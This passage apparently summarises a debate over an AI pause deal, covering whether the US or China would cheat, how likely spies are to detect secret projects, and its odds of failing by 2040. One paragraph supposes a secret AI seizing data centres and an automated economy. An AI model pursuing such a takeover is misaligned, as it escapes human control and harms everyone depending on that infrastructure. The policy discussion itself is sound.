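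The two also disagree about how governments would behave. The reader doubts that the United States or China would cheat if fear of AI had led them to destroy their own EUV machines. The reader also puts the chance that spies would discover a secret project above 70%, and expects the other side to bomb it. Another participant objects that each country could still gain power by building slightly more capable AI than its rival, no matter how dangerous both thought AI was. The reader answers that countries sometimes keep their word even when breaking it would benefit them.

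The reader also thinks that a secret AI would have less to seize in a world with few chips and robots than under Plan A, where it could try to take over huge data centres and an automated economy. That is a fair point against measuring the danger only by the project's lead in compute.

The reader hopes that a long pause would give the great powers another century to become as close as France and Germany are now. Plan A expects its agreement to decay, and proposes using capable AI for safety research before it does. It estimates about a 10% chance that a secret project reaches the level of top human experts undetected before 2040, and about a 50% chance that the deal itself fails or badly weakens by then. If the deal is more likely to collapse openly than to be evaded in secret, the years needed to rebuild the plants may matter more than any hidden chips.
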